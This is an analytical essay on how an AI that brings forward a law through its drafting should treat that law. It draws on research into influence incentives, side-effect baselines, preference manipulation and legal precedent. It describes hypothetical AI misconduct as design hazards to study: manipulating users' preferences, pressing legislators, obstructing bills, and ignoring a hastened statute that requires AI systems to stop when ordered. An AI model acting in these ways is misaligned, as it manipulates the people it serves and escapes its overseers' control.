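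Anchoring an AI to the past may also hold back the people who use it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose assistants pull them towards a running average of their own earlier values while conditions change. When the change is steady, the gap between a person's values and those that suit the new conditions is proportional to $(\alpha+\lambda)/\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is the speed at which it updates. With both at the default of 0.1, the gap is twice as large as with no pull. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the gap is eleven times as large as with no pull, and it grows without limit as the update speed approaches zero. The model assumes both the pull and the ideal values, so it shows only how this could happen. If the same effect occurred with payments,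 companies that relied on an AI with a frozen limit would be slow to adapt to a new limit.

With a *state baseline*, the designers use a general rule for how the delicate part tends to change. Suppose legislators have usually raised the payment limit every eight years, and last did so just before year 0. The AI would expect the next rise in year 8. The designers don't need to model the briefs or the legislators, but the rule leaves out the bill under discussion, which would have passed in year 5. Once AI systems have influenced many amendments, a rule based on past practice will include their influence.

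With a *policy baseline*, the designers simulate what would happen if the agent followed some trustworthy default policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice when a good simulation is possible. If the default policy is to write no briefs, the simulation gives the true no-influence path, on which the limit rises in year 5.

| Baseline, calculated once in year 0 | Limit applied in year 3 | Limit applied in year 6 | Limit applied in year 9 |
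|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| State baseline (a rise to 50,000 every eight years) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Policy baseline (no briefs) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The default policy needs care, because doing nothing is not always neutral. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so a comparison with doing nothing would excuse it for spilling coffee on the seats. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also warns that the usual inaction baselines do not always represent safe policies. If a legislature depends on an AI to draft its bills and the AI did nothing, it might pass no laws for a year. If the AI had never existed, the legislature would have employed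 human drafters and perhaps passed the amendment on time. These two defaults give different dates, and only the second matches what people ordinarily mean by a law that would have passed anyway.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long way, the ice cream melts and the agent gets a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate part of the world.

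An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. A separate score subtracts 11 for the push, which gives this agent −1. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person would stay on the path even after a push. The short way then seems to lead nowhere, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1 on both measures.

The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After an accident, it took the short way, which the person no longer blocked. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its average score with the penalty fell only to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. The agent responds to any change in the person's position, including changes it caused by mistake, but it does not use that position as a means to an end.

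Their larger experiment simulated content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who liked their recommendations became more active, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring recommendation systems replaced the worst, which favoured systems that made users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but left the systems free to earn users' loyalty. They changed the selection score so that it no longer rewarded shifts in preference. They used the users' starting preferences as the fixed state. The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step, and the policy baseline simulated random recommendations.

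Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations, because users came to like whatever they saw. Removing an agent's incentive to change something makes the agent safe only if its normal behavior would not change that thing much anyway.

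Legislation may not meet this condition. An AI that drafts bills quickly and accurately will bring some laws forward even if it has nothing to gain from them. If its developers keep the versions that complete the most payments under the actual law, they may favour versions whose briefs happen to loosen that law. In the simulation, the protection worked through the selection score, so developers would have to apply a discount to that score as well as in the AI's own planning.

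### When the baseline restarts from the present

The agent's response to its own accidental push follows from how the baseline works. The policy baseline draws the future value of the delicate part from

$$p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t, z_t),$$

the probability of each value $n$ steps from now, given the present state of everything else ($s_t$) and of the delicate part ($z_t$), if the default policy $\bar\pi$ took over at once. The fixed state in their general formula is simply $z_t$, the value at present. Both calculations start again at every step.

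In year 0, the forecast for the payment limit is 10,000 until year 5, so the AI gains nothing by writing briefs. In year 3, the limit is already 50,000. The forecast now covers what legislators would do from year 3 without further briefs, so the AI pays. A restarted baseline accepts a law that has already been hastened and removes only the motive for future influence. That is enough if the discount is meant to keep the AI's advice to legislators unbiased, but not if it is meant to prevent the AI from ever benefiting from its own influence, because the AI has the higher limit four years early.

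In another design, the agent pursues the reward function that would have existed under a safe policy. Everitt and colleagues represent this with two copies of the world, one following the agent's real actions and the other following the safe policy from the beginning. The agent acts in the real copy but takes its reward function from the safe-policy copy. In the payment example, the limit in the safe-policy copy is 10,000 in year 3 and 50,000 in year 6, as treating the amendment as delayed requires. However, the design gives the agent a reason to find out what would have happened in that copy, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate people for such information. An AI that needed to know when the amendment would otherwise have passed might similarly press legislators about how they would have voted.

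Research on side effects has explored the same choice of starting point, although there the agent pays a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in simulated grids:

- *The starting state*: the agent pays for any difference from the world as it was at the start. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and under two of the three measures of difference the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it.
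- *Inaction from the start*: the agent pays for any difference from the world in which it never acted. In another grid, it earned a reward by lifting a vase off a belt before the vase broke. Under most versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without it.
- *Inaction at the last step*: the agent pays only for what its latest action changed. It left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

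Such a penalty would be a poor way to discount laws. If the baseline were inaction from the start, an AI that had hastened the amendment would have a reason to get it repealed. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an agent under this baseline should reverse its past effects whatever harm the reversal does, and here repeal would harm companies that had come to rely on the higher limit. Treating the amendment as delayed doesn't have this effect, because the AI isn't penalized for the difference between the two worlds and only chooses which limit to apply to its own payments.

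The baseline that looks back only one step has a different weakness, which does apply to laws. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Briefs also take time to work. By the day of the vote in year 1, the amendment will pass whatever the AI does next, so an AI that checked its influence only one step back would almost never find that it had hastened a law. Krakovna and colleagues solve this problem by projecting, at the time of each action, the future with and without it. The legal equivalent would be to record, when the briefs go out, the amendment's expected passage dates with and without them.

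### What experiments can and cannot measure

Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally cannot determine the path-specific score for effects that take more than one time step. They rely on a result that Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005. The problem arises when an action changes something that then affects the reward by two routes, only one of which counts towards the score.

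Suppose that in year 0 the AI recommends reorganising its organisation's accounts department. The reorganisation speeds up payments directly, but it also impresses visiting legislators, who then raise the limit. Only the direct effect should count. To separate the two effects, the developer would have to know how fast payments would be if the department had been reorganised but the legislators had seen it as it was before. No experiment can measure this, because the same department cannot be both reorganised and left as it was.

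Experiments can still provide part of the answer. If many legislatures debated similar amendments and a random half of them received AI briefs, the difference in average dates would show how much the briefs hasten such amendments overall, but not when a particular legislature would have acted without one. In a simulation, a programmer can calculate the path-specific score directly, but its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated legislature is. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can learn to estimate the world that follows the safe policy if the same stable causes operate there as in the real world.

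An inaccurate estimate may still remove the motive to influence the law. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all their approximations do so, provided that the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose an independent office predicts in year 0, before the AI has written anything, that the limit would rise in year 7 without AI influence. The AI then wrongly applies the old limit in years 5 and 6, but no brief it writes can bring forward the date when it starts applying the new one. An estimate made in year 3 is riskier even if it is more accurate, because the AI could gain by making the amendment look inevitable before then.

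### Which version of a changing standard counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve when its actions can change them. They write $\theta_t$ for the person's preferences at time $t$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for a policy of doing nothing. They say an AI influences someone if the likely course of that person's preferences differs from what it would be under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. This definition counts both delaying and hastening a change as influence, so it avoids the asymmetry in Bennett's account of causes.

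Three of the eight objectives compared match the ways of treating a law that the AI's influence only brought forward. Each of the eight is a sum over $H$ time steps, and the AI maximises the sum's expected value.

*Initial reward* judges everything by the preferences the person had at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

This is closest to treating the amendment as absent, although, like a fixed state, it ignores all other amendments too.

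*Natural-shifts reward* judges each step by the preferences that the person would have had by then without the AI, weighted by their probability:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

This corresponds to treating the amendment as delayed. The probabilities run from the start and do not restart at each step.

*Real-time reward* judges each step by the person's actual preferences at that moment, which corresponds to treating the amendment as valid:

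$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues find a flaw in both real-time reward and initial reward. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing scores +100. Over more than two steps, an AI that maximises real-time reward will therefore convert him. An AI that maximises initial reward will leave him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer and later happens to stop believing, it will try to convert him back, because it still serves his original preferences.

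Natural-shifts reward avoids this kind of lock-in, but it gives up any improvement the AI could make to someone's preferences. It can also still give the AI a reason to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves the ambition he would have had without the AI's influence will push him into poetry, which will change his preferences and make him miserable. The legal counterpart is an AI whose task depends on changing the law. If a client asks it to win a higher limit, it will campaign for one even if it never uses the new limit itself. Discounting removes only the incentive that comes from the AI's own legal limits.

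The other five objectives either leave some incentive for harmful influence or prevent the AI from doing much. The legal counterparts in the table are analogies and not part of the original analysis.

| Objective | Closest legal counterpart | Flaw that Carroll and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The law in force at each moment | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | The law in force at the end, applied to everything before it | Ignores earlier objections, so gives influence an even freer hand |
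| Initial reward | The law in force when the AI started | Locks in the starting point and can still reward influence |
| Natural-shifts reward | The law on the no-influence path | Gives up improvements and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The law in force, but the AI must leave legislation on the no-influence path | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The law in force now, with no planning for later | Can still reward quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
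| Privileged reward | One chosen body of law, such as a constitution | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Only conduct that is at least as good as inaction under every version of the law | Inaction may be the only option left |

They trace these flaws to a common source. Someone's earlier and later preferences can conflict over what the AI should do, and the mathematics does not determine which has authority. Their examples assume that the AI knows all the preferences and how they change, so better information would not solve the problem. They suggest that the model could extend to a whole society's changing values. Unlike private preferences, statutes are subject to legal rules about which version is in force. Those rules count against discounting, but they do not remove the incentive problem.

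### How much an AI gains by hastening a law

Carroll and colleagues also consider cases where a person's preferences change only if the AI acts to change them, and can never change back. They prove that if the best average reward is higher after the change than before it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will influence the person once it plans far enough ahead, however much reward it loses at first.

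This applies to laws that an AI brings about, but not to laws that it hastens, since those would have been passed later anyway. In the example where the higher limit is worth 3 points a year, an AI that brings the amendment about gains 3 points every year for as long as it operates. An AI that hastens the amendment by four years gains only 12 points in total, even if it operates for a century. If writing the briefs loses the AI 20 points, a patient AI would write them to bring the amendment about, but not to hasten it by four years. The incentive to hasten a law therefore depends on how much sooner the law would pass, and is almost zero if the difference is a few days.

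Shortening the agent's planning horizon also weakens the incentive. *MONA* (2025) describes an agent that developers optimise one step at a time, using an approval score that can reflect an overseer's view of long-term consequences. A theorem in the paper shows that when this agent acts, it has a control incentive over the current state and reward but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all of them. If each step lasted a day, an AI trained this way would have no incentive of its own to write briefs in year 0 for a higher limit in year 1. It would still use the higher limit once it took effect, as would an AI with a restarted baseline. Carroll and colleagues caution that some influence pays off within a single step, giving the example of clickbait, which raises a user's interest today and damages trust later.

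### Limits on the size and speed of influence

Instead of removing the incentive, designers could restrict how far an AI may move the law. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a restriction for human preferences. They compare the preferences expected under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and call the distance between them at time $t$

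$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

An AI may act only if the sum of these distances over time stays within a budget $B$ and the distance at each step stays within $\delta_{\max}$. The budget is meant to limit the total amount of change, and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit its speed.

Suppose the distance is the difference between the two payment limits, counted once a year. The briefs create a difference of 40,000 that lasts four years, which uses 160,000 of the budget. A budget of 80,000 would let the AI bring the same amendment forward by two years. A law that would never have passed without the AI adds to the total every year, so over a long enough period it will exceed any budget. Delays also count, so an AI that delayed the cut from 10,000 to 5,000 by four years would use 20,000.

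The speed limit works less well for statutes than for preferences, which can shift a little at a time. An amendment can raise a payment limit from 10,000 to 50,000 in a day. If $\delta_{\max}$ is below 40,000, the AI may not knowingly bring that amendment forward even by a year, and if it is higher, this restriction never applies. Because the formula uses expected values, it would allow briefs that had only a small chance of success. As written, it also restricts the distance between the two paths at any moment rather than how fast they separate, so it would eventually stop slow as well as sudden influence.

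Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and both tolerances for others to choose. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing trends include serious harm, such as discrimination. An AI that helped end a discriminatory law four years early would use up its budget just as if it had helped extend one.

Any such restriction has to apply throughout the AI's working life. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice but can cultivate its user's reliance on it. He proves that checking the AI's influence at the start cannot guarantee a useful limit on how much control the user eventually loses, because the AI's messages change that influence. In his numerical example, the AI gains by cultivating reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A permanent cap on influence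 limits how much control the user can lose from then on, while frequent resets can remove the incentive to build reliance.

For an AI that advises a legislature, a reset might mean starting each session with a system that has no memory of the last one. Legislators would still remember how useful its predecessor had been, and Oberman notes that resets do little to limit influence over users who start with high trust. Neither resets nor caps affect laws that have already passed. As Oberman writes, "capping future influence does not undo past steering". A cap introduced in year 2 would leave the payment limit at 50,000, and the AI would still have to decide which limit to follow in year 3.

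## Absent, delayed or valid when the later date is known

Suppose everyone knows that the payment limit would have risen in year 5 without the AI's briefs. Nobody knows this about a real bill, but assuming it lets us ask what the AI should do with the date before asking how it could find the date. Under the three treatments, the AI then gets the higher limit for different numbers of years, so it has reason to do different things before legislators vote.

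### Ten years of payments

The amendment passes after 1 year, so an AI that treats it as valid can send payments of up to 50,000 on its own for 9 of the first 10 years. An AI that treats it as delayed has this higher limit from year 5, for 5 of those years, the same as if it had written no briefs. An AI that treats it as absent never has the higher limit.

The same comparison works for any dates. Let $a$ be the year the amendment passes, $b$ the later year it would have passed without the AI, and $T$ the number of years the AI operates, with $b < T$.

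| Treatment | Years with the higher limit | Change caused by writing the briefs | Change in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| As valid | 9 | 4 more | $b-a$ |
| As delayed | 5 | None | $0$ |
| As absent | 0 | 5 fewer | $-(T-b)$ |

Only the delayed treatment leaves the AI in the position it would have been in without its influence. Treating the amendment as valid rewards the AI for bringing it forward, and the reward grows the further forward the AI brings it.

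Treating the amendment as absent leaves the AI worse off than if it had stayed out of legislation. The loss, $T-b$, does not depend on how far the AI moved the vote. The AI loses the same five years whether its brief brings the amendment forward by a day or by four years, and it loses nothing if the brief has no effect. If legislators ask the AI to check the bill for errors, it does best to decline, or to work so slowly that the bill keeps its original date. Even after sending the briefs, it could recover the five years by holding up the bill until year 5, when the delay would be zero. The rule is meant to stop the AI from slanting its advice, but it would give the AI a reason to withhold advice or obstruct the bill.

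Treating a law as delayed sometimes has the same result as treating it as absent. If the amendment would never have passed without the AI, an AI that treats it as delayed never uses it. Treating laws as delayed therefore covers both the laws the AI brought about and those it only hastened with one rule. The two treatments also agree for an AI that its owner retires before year 5.

### Head starts in business and in Congress

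American judges have had to choose between similar options when a company used a rival's trade secret to reach the market early. In a 1965 case summarised in LexPlug's *Winston Research Corp v 3M Corp*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to ban the use of the secrets permanently, because that would have hindered competition and made it harder for employees to change jobs. It also refused to allow their use immediately, because a disloyal employee would then have kept the benefit of his breach. It approved a ban for roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to develop the product once the information was public.

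The same court applied this rule to ski manufacturing in 1974, in *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc* (OpenJurist). The trial judge had barred Head from using one of K-2's secrets for two years and another for one year. The appeals court agreed that a ban should last as long as Head would have needed to obtain the secret legitimately. Each secret had its own ban period, and each law that the AI's influence brought forward would likewise have its own delay.

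Unlike the defendants in these cases, who had misused secrets, the AI has misused nothing. But the courts set the length of the ban to cancel a head start, not to punish the defendant. Their reasoning about length can also apply to an advantage gained honestly, if there is a separate reason to take it away.

Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that raises or cuts the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of Representatives. The law is valid, and the delay applies without any proof of corruption. The length of the delay doesn't depend on when Congress would have changed the pay without the members' self-interest, and members who win re-election still collect the money. The rule is therefore cruder than treating a law as delayed until it would have passed anyway, but it shows that a legal system can accept a law as valid and still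 postpone its benefit to the people who made it.

### The case for following the law in force

The strongest argument against discounting is that the rules on the no-influence path are not law. *Law-Following AI* recommends aligning AI with law partly because, in a republic, the law has more moral legitimacy than any other single source of values. A bill needs the approval of separate bodies elected by different groups of voters. People largely agree on where to find the law, and courts settle disputes about it. In year 3 the limit of 10,000 has none of this support, because legislators have replaced it. A supplier who disagreed with the AI's account of the no-influence path could not ask a court to decide which account was correct.

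Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. They are discussing unjust laws, but the warning also applies to an AI that disregards statutes because of their history. For example, two AI systems in the same office could apply different payment limits because only one had worked on the bill.

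Courts have generally refused to inquire into who procured a statute. The best-known American case is the Supreme Court's *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). In January 1795, Georgia's legislature passed an act to sell huge tracts of land to four companies. According to the pleadings, buyers had promised shares in the land to legislators who voted for the sale. A new legislature declared the act void in February 1796 and ordered officials to strike it from the public records. By then, some of the land had been resold. Years later, Robert Fletcher bought 15,000 acres from John Peck for $3,000, then sued him, arguing that Georgia still owned the land because the act was corrupt.

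The court upheld the title. Chief Justice John Marshall held that a court could not treat an act as void in a private lawsuit because some legislators had impure motives, if the legislature had the constitutional power to pass the act and the act had the required form. His opinion, printed in Milestone Documents' *Fletcher v. Peck*, lists questions that a different rule would raise, including whether it would take direct corruption or just any undue influence to void an act, how many members it must have affected, and whether the act would still be void if the nation wanted it. An AI that discounts laws because of its own influence has to answer versions of all these questions about itself.

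British courts have been just as firm. In *Lee v Bude and Torrington Junction Railway Co* (1871), someone alleged that false statements had induced Parliament to pass an act. Mr Justice Willes replied that "it is for the legislature to correct it by repealing it", and that the courts had to obey the act until then.

The House of Lords' decision in *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974) comes closer to discounting. Some railway acts from before 1845 provided that if a line closed, its land would pass to the neighbouring owners. The British Railways Board expected many closures, so it promoted a bill to cancel these provisions, and Parliament passed it in 1968. George Pickin, who wanted to preserve railways, paid ten shillings for an interest in a closed branch line in Somerset to challenge the Board. He alleged that it had obtained the cancellation by misleading Parliament.

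In *Pickin v British Railways Board*, Pickin asked the court either to disregard the provision or to leave it in force but make the Board hold its benefit in trust for him. His second request resembles discounting, because the provision would have stood but the Board, which had procured it, would have lost what it gained. The Lords struck out both claims. Lord Reid called the idea that a court could disregard an act of Parliament "strange and startling", and Lord Morris said that it was for Parliament to decide whether its own procedures had been followed. Under the related enrolled bill rule, American federal courts treat a bill signed by the presiding officers of both houses as conclusive proof of what Congress passed.

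There are also practical reasons to follow the amendment. Suppliers may have planned around faster payment, and an organisation whose AI waits for approval until year 5 competes with organisations whose systems don't wait. The organisation could avoid the wait by using one system to write briefs and another to make payments. Kolt notes that agents that appear different may share a base model, pass on its values and behave in highly correlated ways. If the two systems are nearly identical, applying the discount only to the one that wrote the briefs achieves little.

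Most of these arguments are weaker than they first appear when applied to discounting a higher limit. *Fletcher* protected people who had bought land without knowing of any fraud, and Marshall said that the bribery would have justified cancelling the grant as far as it concerned the guilty. Discounting similarly leaves the amendment in force for every other person and company. *Pickin* is harder to distinguish, since the Lords refused to take the benefit away even from the body accused of deceit. But that case was about the powers of judges, and an AI can ask permission to make a payment without any court disregarding the statute. An organisation may lawfully require approval for payments that the statute would let its AI make alone, and many already impose stricter limits on their staff than the law does.

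A defender of the valid treatment can reply that a company that lobbied for a higher limit may use it immediately, so its AI should be able to as well. This reply is persuasive for an AI that only passes on its client's arguments. But an AI that drafts bills at legislators' request is more like a member of Congress voting on congressional pay, and the Constitution delays those pay changes. This comparison also supports the proposal by Kolt and colleagues to limit AI's role in lawmaking, which would make discounting unnecessary, but only for laws that legislators were willing to write without AI.

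### The case for ignoring the law permanently

Treating a law as absent has a clear advantage because nobody needs to estimate the later date. The AI can keep a list of laws that its influence changed and ignore them all. It cannot gain by exaggerating how soon a law would have passed anyway, and people checking its conduct in year 30 need only the list. This strict rule may also deter influence more reliably than one that removes only the calculated gain. If a law loosens a limit and the estimated date is slightly too early, treating the law as delayed still leaves the AI a small reward, while treating it as absent leaves none.

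The first advantage disappears when the date is known. Even when it is unknown, the list still requires a judgment about the no-influence path, because the AI has to keep off the list any law whose date it did not change. If the AI operates for ten years and the law's natural date is year 5, the difference between having no effect and bringing the law forward by one day is five years of the higher limit. The AI would therefore have most to gain from disputing the smallest effects, which are also the hardest to detect. Under the delayed treatment, a one-day error about the date changes the time under the higher limit by only one day.

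Permanent exclusion also causes a problem when legislators amend the law again. Suppose that in year 7, with no AI involved, they replace the words "50,000" with "60,000". An AI that treats the earlier amendment as absent is following a text that says "10,000", so the new amendment has nothing to replace. If the AI ignores the new amendment, it is discounting a law it had no part in. If it accepts the limit of 60,000, it also benefits from the earlier change. An AI that treats the earlier amendment as delayed would have the same problem if the later one came in year 3, but by year 7 it is reading the same text as everyone else.

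Someone who thinks AI should take no part in lawmaking may welcome the extra deterrence. A direct ban would serve that aim better, because people could enforce it when the AI sends a brief instead of relying on the AI to limit itself for decades afterwards. The deterrence also works only for laws that give the AI more freedom.

### When the amendment tightens the rule

In the tightening version of the example, the limit falls to 5,000 in year 1 instead of year 5. An AI that follows either discounting treatment sends 7,000 in year 3 without approval, which breaks the law in force.

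The court decisions now apply in full, and obeying the limit is not a matter of self-restraint. If a prosecutor asked why the AI ignored the limit, it would be no defence that the legislature would otherwise have waited until year 5. Willes said that the courts must obey even an improperly obtained act while it exists. A system that disobeys a valid criminal or safety statute because it worked on the bill is not a law-following AI in any ordinary sense.

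The consequences can be much worse than an unapproved payment. Suppose an AI's careful drafting gets a statute passed four years early, and the statute requires AI systems to stop when an authorised person tells them to. An AI that treats the statute as delayed could ignore orders to stop during those four years, and one that treats it as absent could ignore them for ever.

Treating the law as absent also creates bad incentives. Without any AI influence, the AI could have sent payments of 7,000 on its own for only the first five years. If it hastens the lower limit and then treats it as absent, it can do so for all ten. An AI that gained from such freedom would have reason to offer help with every restriction that was going to pass anyway, because bringing each one forward by a week would permanently exempt it.

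Treating the lower limit as valid leaves the AI with only one year, so it has a reason not to help the restriction pass sooner. Treating it as delayed removes this motive, because the AI keeps its original five years. For a tightening amendment, the treatment with the best incentives therefore requires the AI to break the law for four years.

### Obeying both versions

An obvious repair is to let the AI act only when both the actual law and the discounted law would allow it. Let $P_t$ be the set of acts that the law in force permits at time $t$, and $P^0_t$ the set that the law of the no-influence path would permit. The AI chooses from

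$$A_t=P_t\cap P^0_t,$$

the acts that belong to both sets. In year 3 the hastened rise to 50,000 gives it a working limit of 10,000, because the discounted law is stricter. The hastened cut to 5,000 gives it a working limit of 5,000, because the actual law is stricter. By year 5 the two versions agree.

The rule also covers an AI that postpones amendments. The next table assumes that the AI operates for ten years and moves each amendment by four, either from year 5 to year 1 or from year 1 to year 5. It shows how many years of the more generous limit the AI gains or loses compared with having no influence. "Both" combines the law in force with treating the amendment as delayed. For a postponed amendment, the latter means using the earlier date on which it would have passed.

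| What the AI does | As valid | As delayed | As absent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastens a loosening amendment | +4 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Postpones a loosening amendment | −4 | 0 | −9 | −4 |
| Hastens a tightening amendment | −4 | 0 | +5 | −4 |
| Postpones a tightening amendment | +4 | 0 | +9 | 0 |

The delayed column contains only zeros, but in the two middle rows the AI gets them by breaking the law in force. Under the combined rule, it never breaks that law and never gains by moving a date in either direction, though it can still lose. If it loses by postponing a looser limit, that does no harm, since the loss only discourages obstruction. It is more awkward if the AI loses by hastening a stricter limit, because legislators may want its help with restrictions on AI.

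Designers could reduce that problem by separating how the AI acts from how it evaluates its plans. When deciding whether to help with a bill, the AI would score its options as if its own limit followed the no-influence path, as in the path-specific designs. When making payments, it would obey both versions. It would have no reason of its own to avoid working on the stricter limit, but would still obey it from year 1. This combination is inferred from those models, and no one appears to have tested it on statutes.

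The combined rule has a drawback when an amendment is a compromise. Suppose legislators raise the limit to 50,000 but, in exchange, require a second check on every new payee. Until year 5, the AI would follow both the old limit and the new check. No legislature chose that combination, and the supporters of each half of the compromise might object to it. The AI would at least break no law, and its excess caution would end with the delay.

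#### Where no act satisfies both

If both versions of the law only forbid things, the AI can usually comply with both by doing nothing. The repair fails when one version requires an act that the other forbids. Suppose the amendment that raises the limit to 50,000 also requires companies to pay invoices below that amount within a day, and human approval takes three days. In year 3 a supplier sends an invoice for 20,000. The discounted law forbids the AI to pay it without human approval, but the law in force requires payment before a human could approve it.

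An AI cannot always obey both the old and new versions of a law. In 1967, for example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. If an AI's advice had brought such a switch forward, a self-driving car that tried to obey both versions could not drive at all, and one that followed the old rule would kill people.

Conflicts will be common in government too, because a rule that gives an official more freedom often gives somebody else a right. For example, an amendment that lets an AI in a benefits office approve larger claims alone may also entitle claimants to a decision within a week. An AI that kept to the old limit could deprive claimants of that right, and they are as innocent as the later buyers in *Fletcher*.

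In a true conflict, the law in force has to prevail, because the discounted law protects nobody's rights and its purpose is to control the AI's incentives. But if every duty overrode the discount, an AI drafting the payment bill could escape its own discount by writing that companies "must" pay within a day where "may" would have been enough.

The AI should therefore look first for a person who can act in its place. The discount limits what the AI does alone, not what its organisation does, so an employee could pay the supplier within the day or take over the benefits decision. The AI should apply the new rule itself only if nobody is available, and it should record that it did so. Looking for a person would not help the self-driving car, but there was little reason to discount that law, because the AI gains nothing from driving on one side of the road rather than the other.

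### Invitation, openness and intention

The AI should still discount a law when legislators asked for its help, though this may seem harsh. Because they invited it, the AI did not intrude on lawmaking, but it still gains the four years, and its advice may not be disinterested. An AI can write about its own position while doing exactly what people asked. The constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko asked models to draft covered such matters as replicating agents and a machine equivalent of "consent" to changes in an agent's own parameters.

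Under the absent treatment, an exception for invited work would be almost unavoidable. Without one, a legislator could take five years of the higher limit away from an AI just by requesting a memo that sped up the bill. The delayed treatment needs no exception, because the AI loses nothing by accepting such a request.

Legislators could also state in the amendment that it applies at once to AI systems that helped to prepare it. Treating the amendment as valid would then have the democratic authority that defenders of this approach appeal to. The clause should come from people who know about the AI's interest, since a waiver drafted by the AI itself would raise the same problem again.

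Disclosure helps legislators make that decision. Kolt and colleagues suggest that institutions could require AI assistants to disclose conflicts of interest, as the law already requires of corporate officers and some professionals in positions of trust. If the AI discloses that the higher limit would let it send larger payments on its own, legislators can read its brief more sceptically or ask someone else to check it. The AI would still have a motive to write a persuasive brief. Disclosure therefore works well alongside discounting, but is a poor substitute for it unless legislators respond with an informed waiver.

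An AI that hid its influence from legislators is unlikely to penalize itself honestly by treating the law as absent, even if its secrecy might seem to call for that harsher treatment. People would do better to repeal the law, or to retrain or withdraw the system.

Intention is the least useful of the three tests. *Law-Following AI* lists the mental element of legal offences as an open problem for AI agents, since it may be hard to say whether an agent was negligent or what it intended. A discount that depended on intention would require settling that question every time. It could also miss an AI that never plans to raise limits but whose briefs favour higher ones only because of how developers selected it.

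There is still a case for leniency towards effects that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a legislator reads an AI's report on office software and decides to bring the payment bill forward. The AI could not have written the report to gain the bill's higher limit, so letting it use that limit would not reward strategic behaviour. Foreseeability is also easier to check than intention, because people can look at what the AI knew when it sent the report. But exempting unforeseeable effects would give the AI a reason to avoid finding out what its reports do, so the test should include what it could easily have discovered.

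## What has been observed of AI's effect on the pace of lawmaking

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that legislators and their staff use AI, and some evidence that AI-generated wording has appeared in bills and at least one statute. There appears to be no published evidence that AI changed when any particular law passed. These are separate findings, because a legislator can use a chatbot without changing a bill's text, and a change to the text need not change the date of the vote.

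### AI-written text in two parliaments

The most careful measurement comes from Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They studied written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish Riksdag, in which members propose that parliament do something. For each country, they had Google's Gemini summarise 1,400 texts from before chatbots were publicly available, then had AI models write new texts from the summaries alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest.

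They used paragraphs from both sets to train a classifier, which gives every word and pair of adjacent words a weight. A weight is positive if the word is more typical of the AI versions. The classifier then adds up

$$s=\alpha+\sum_i w_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value for word or pair $i$ in the text, $w_i$ is its weight and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $s$ is zero or more, the text counts as AI-written. Human authors of British statements tend to write "UK", for instance, where the models prefer "United Kingdom". No single word settles the matter. Swapping that phrase in one AI-written paragraph lowered its score from about 13.6 to 8.8, still far above zero.

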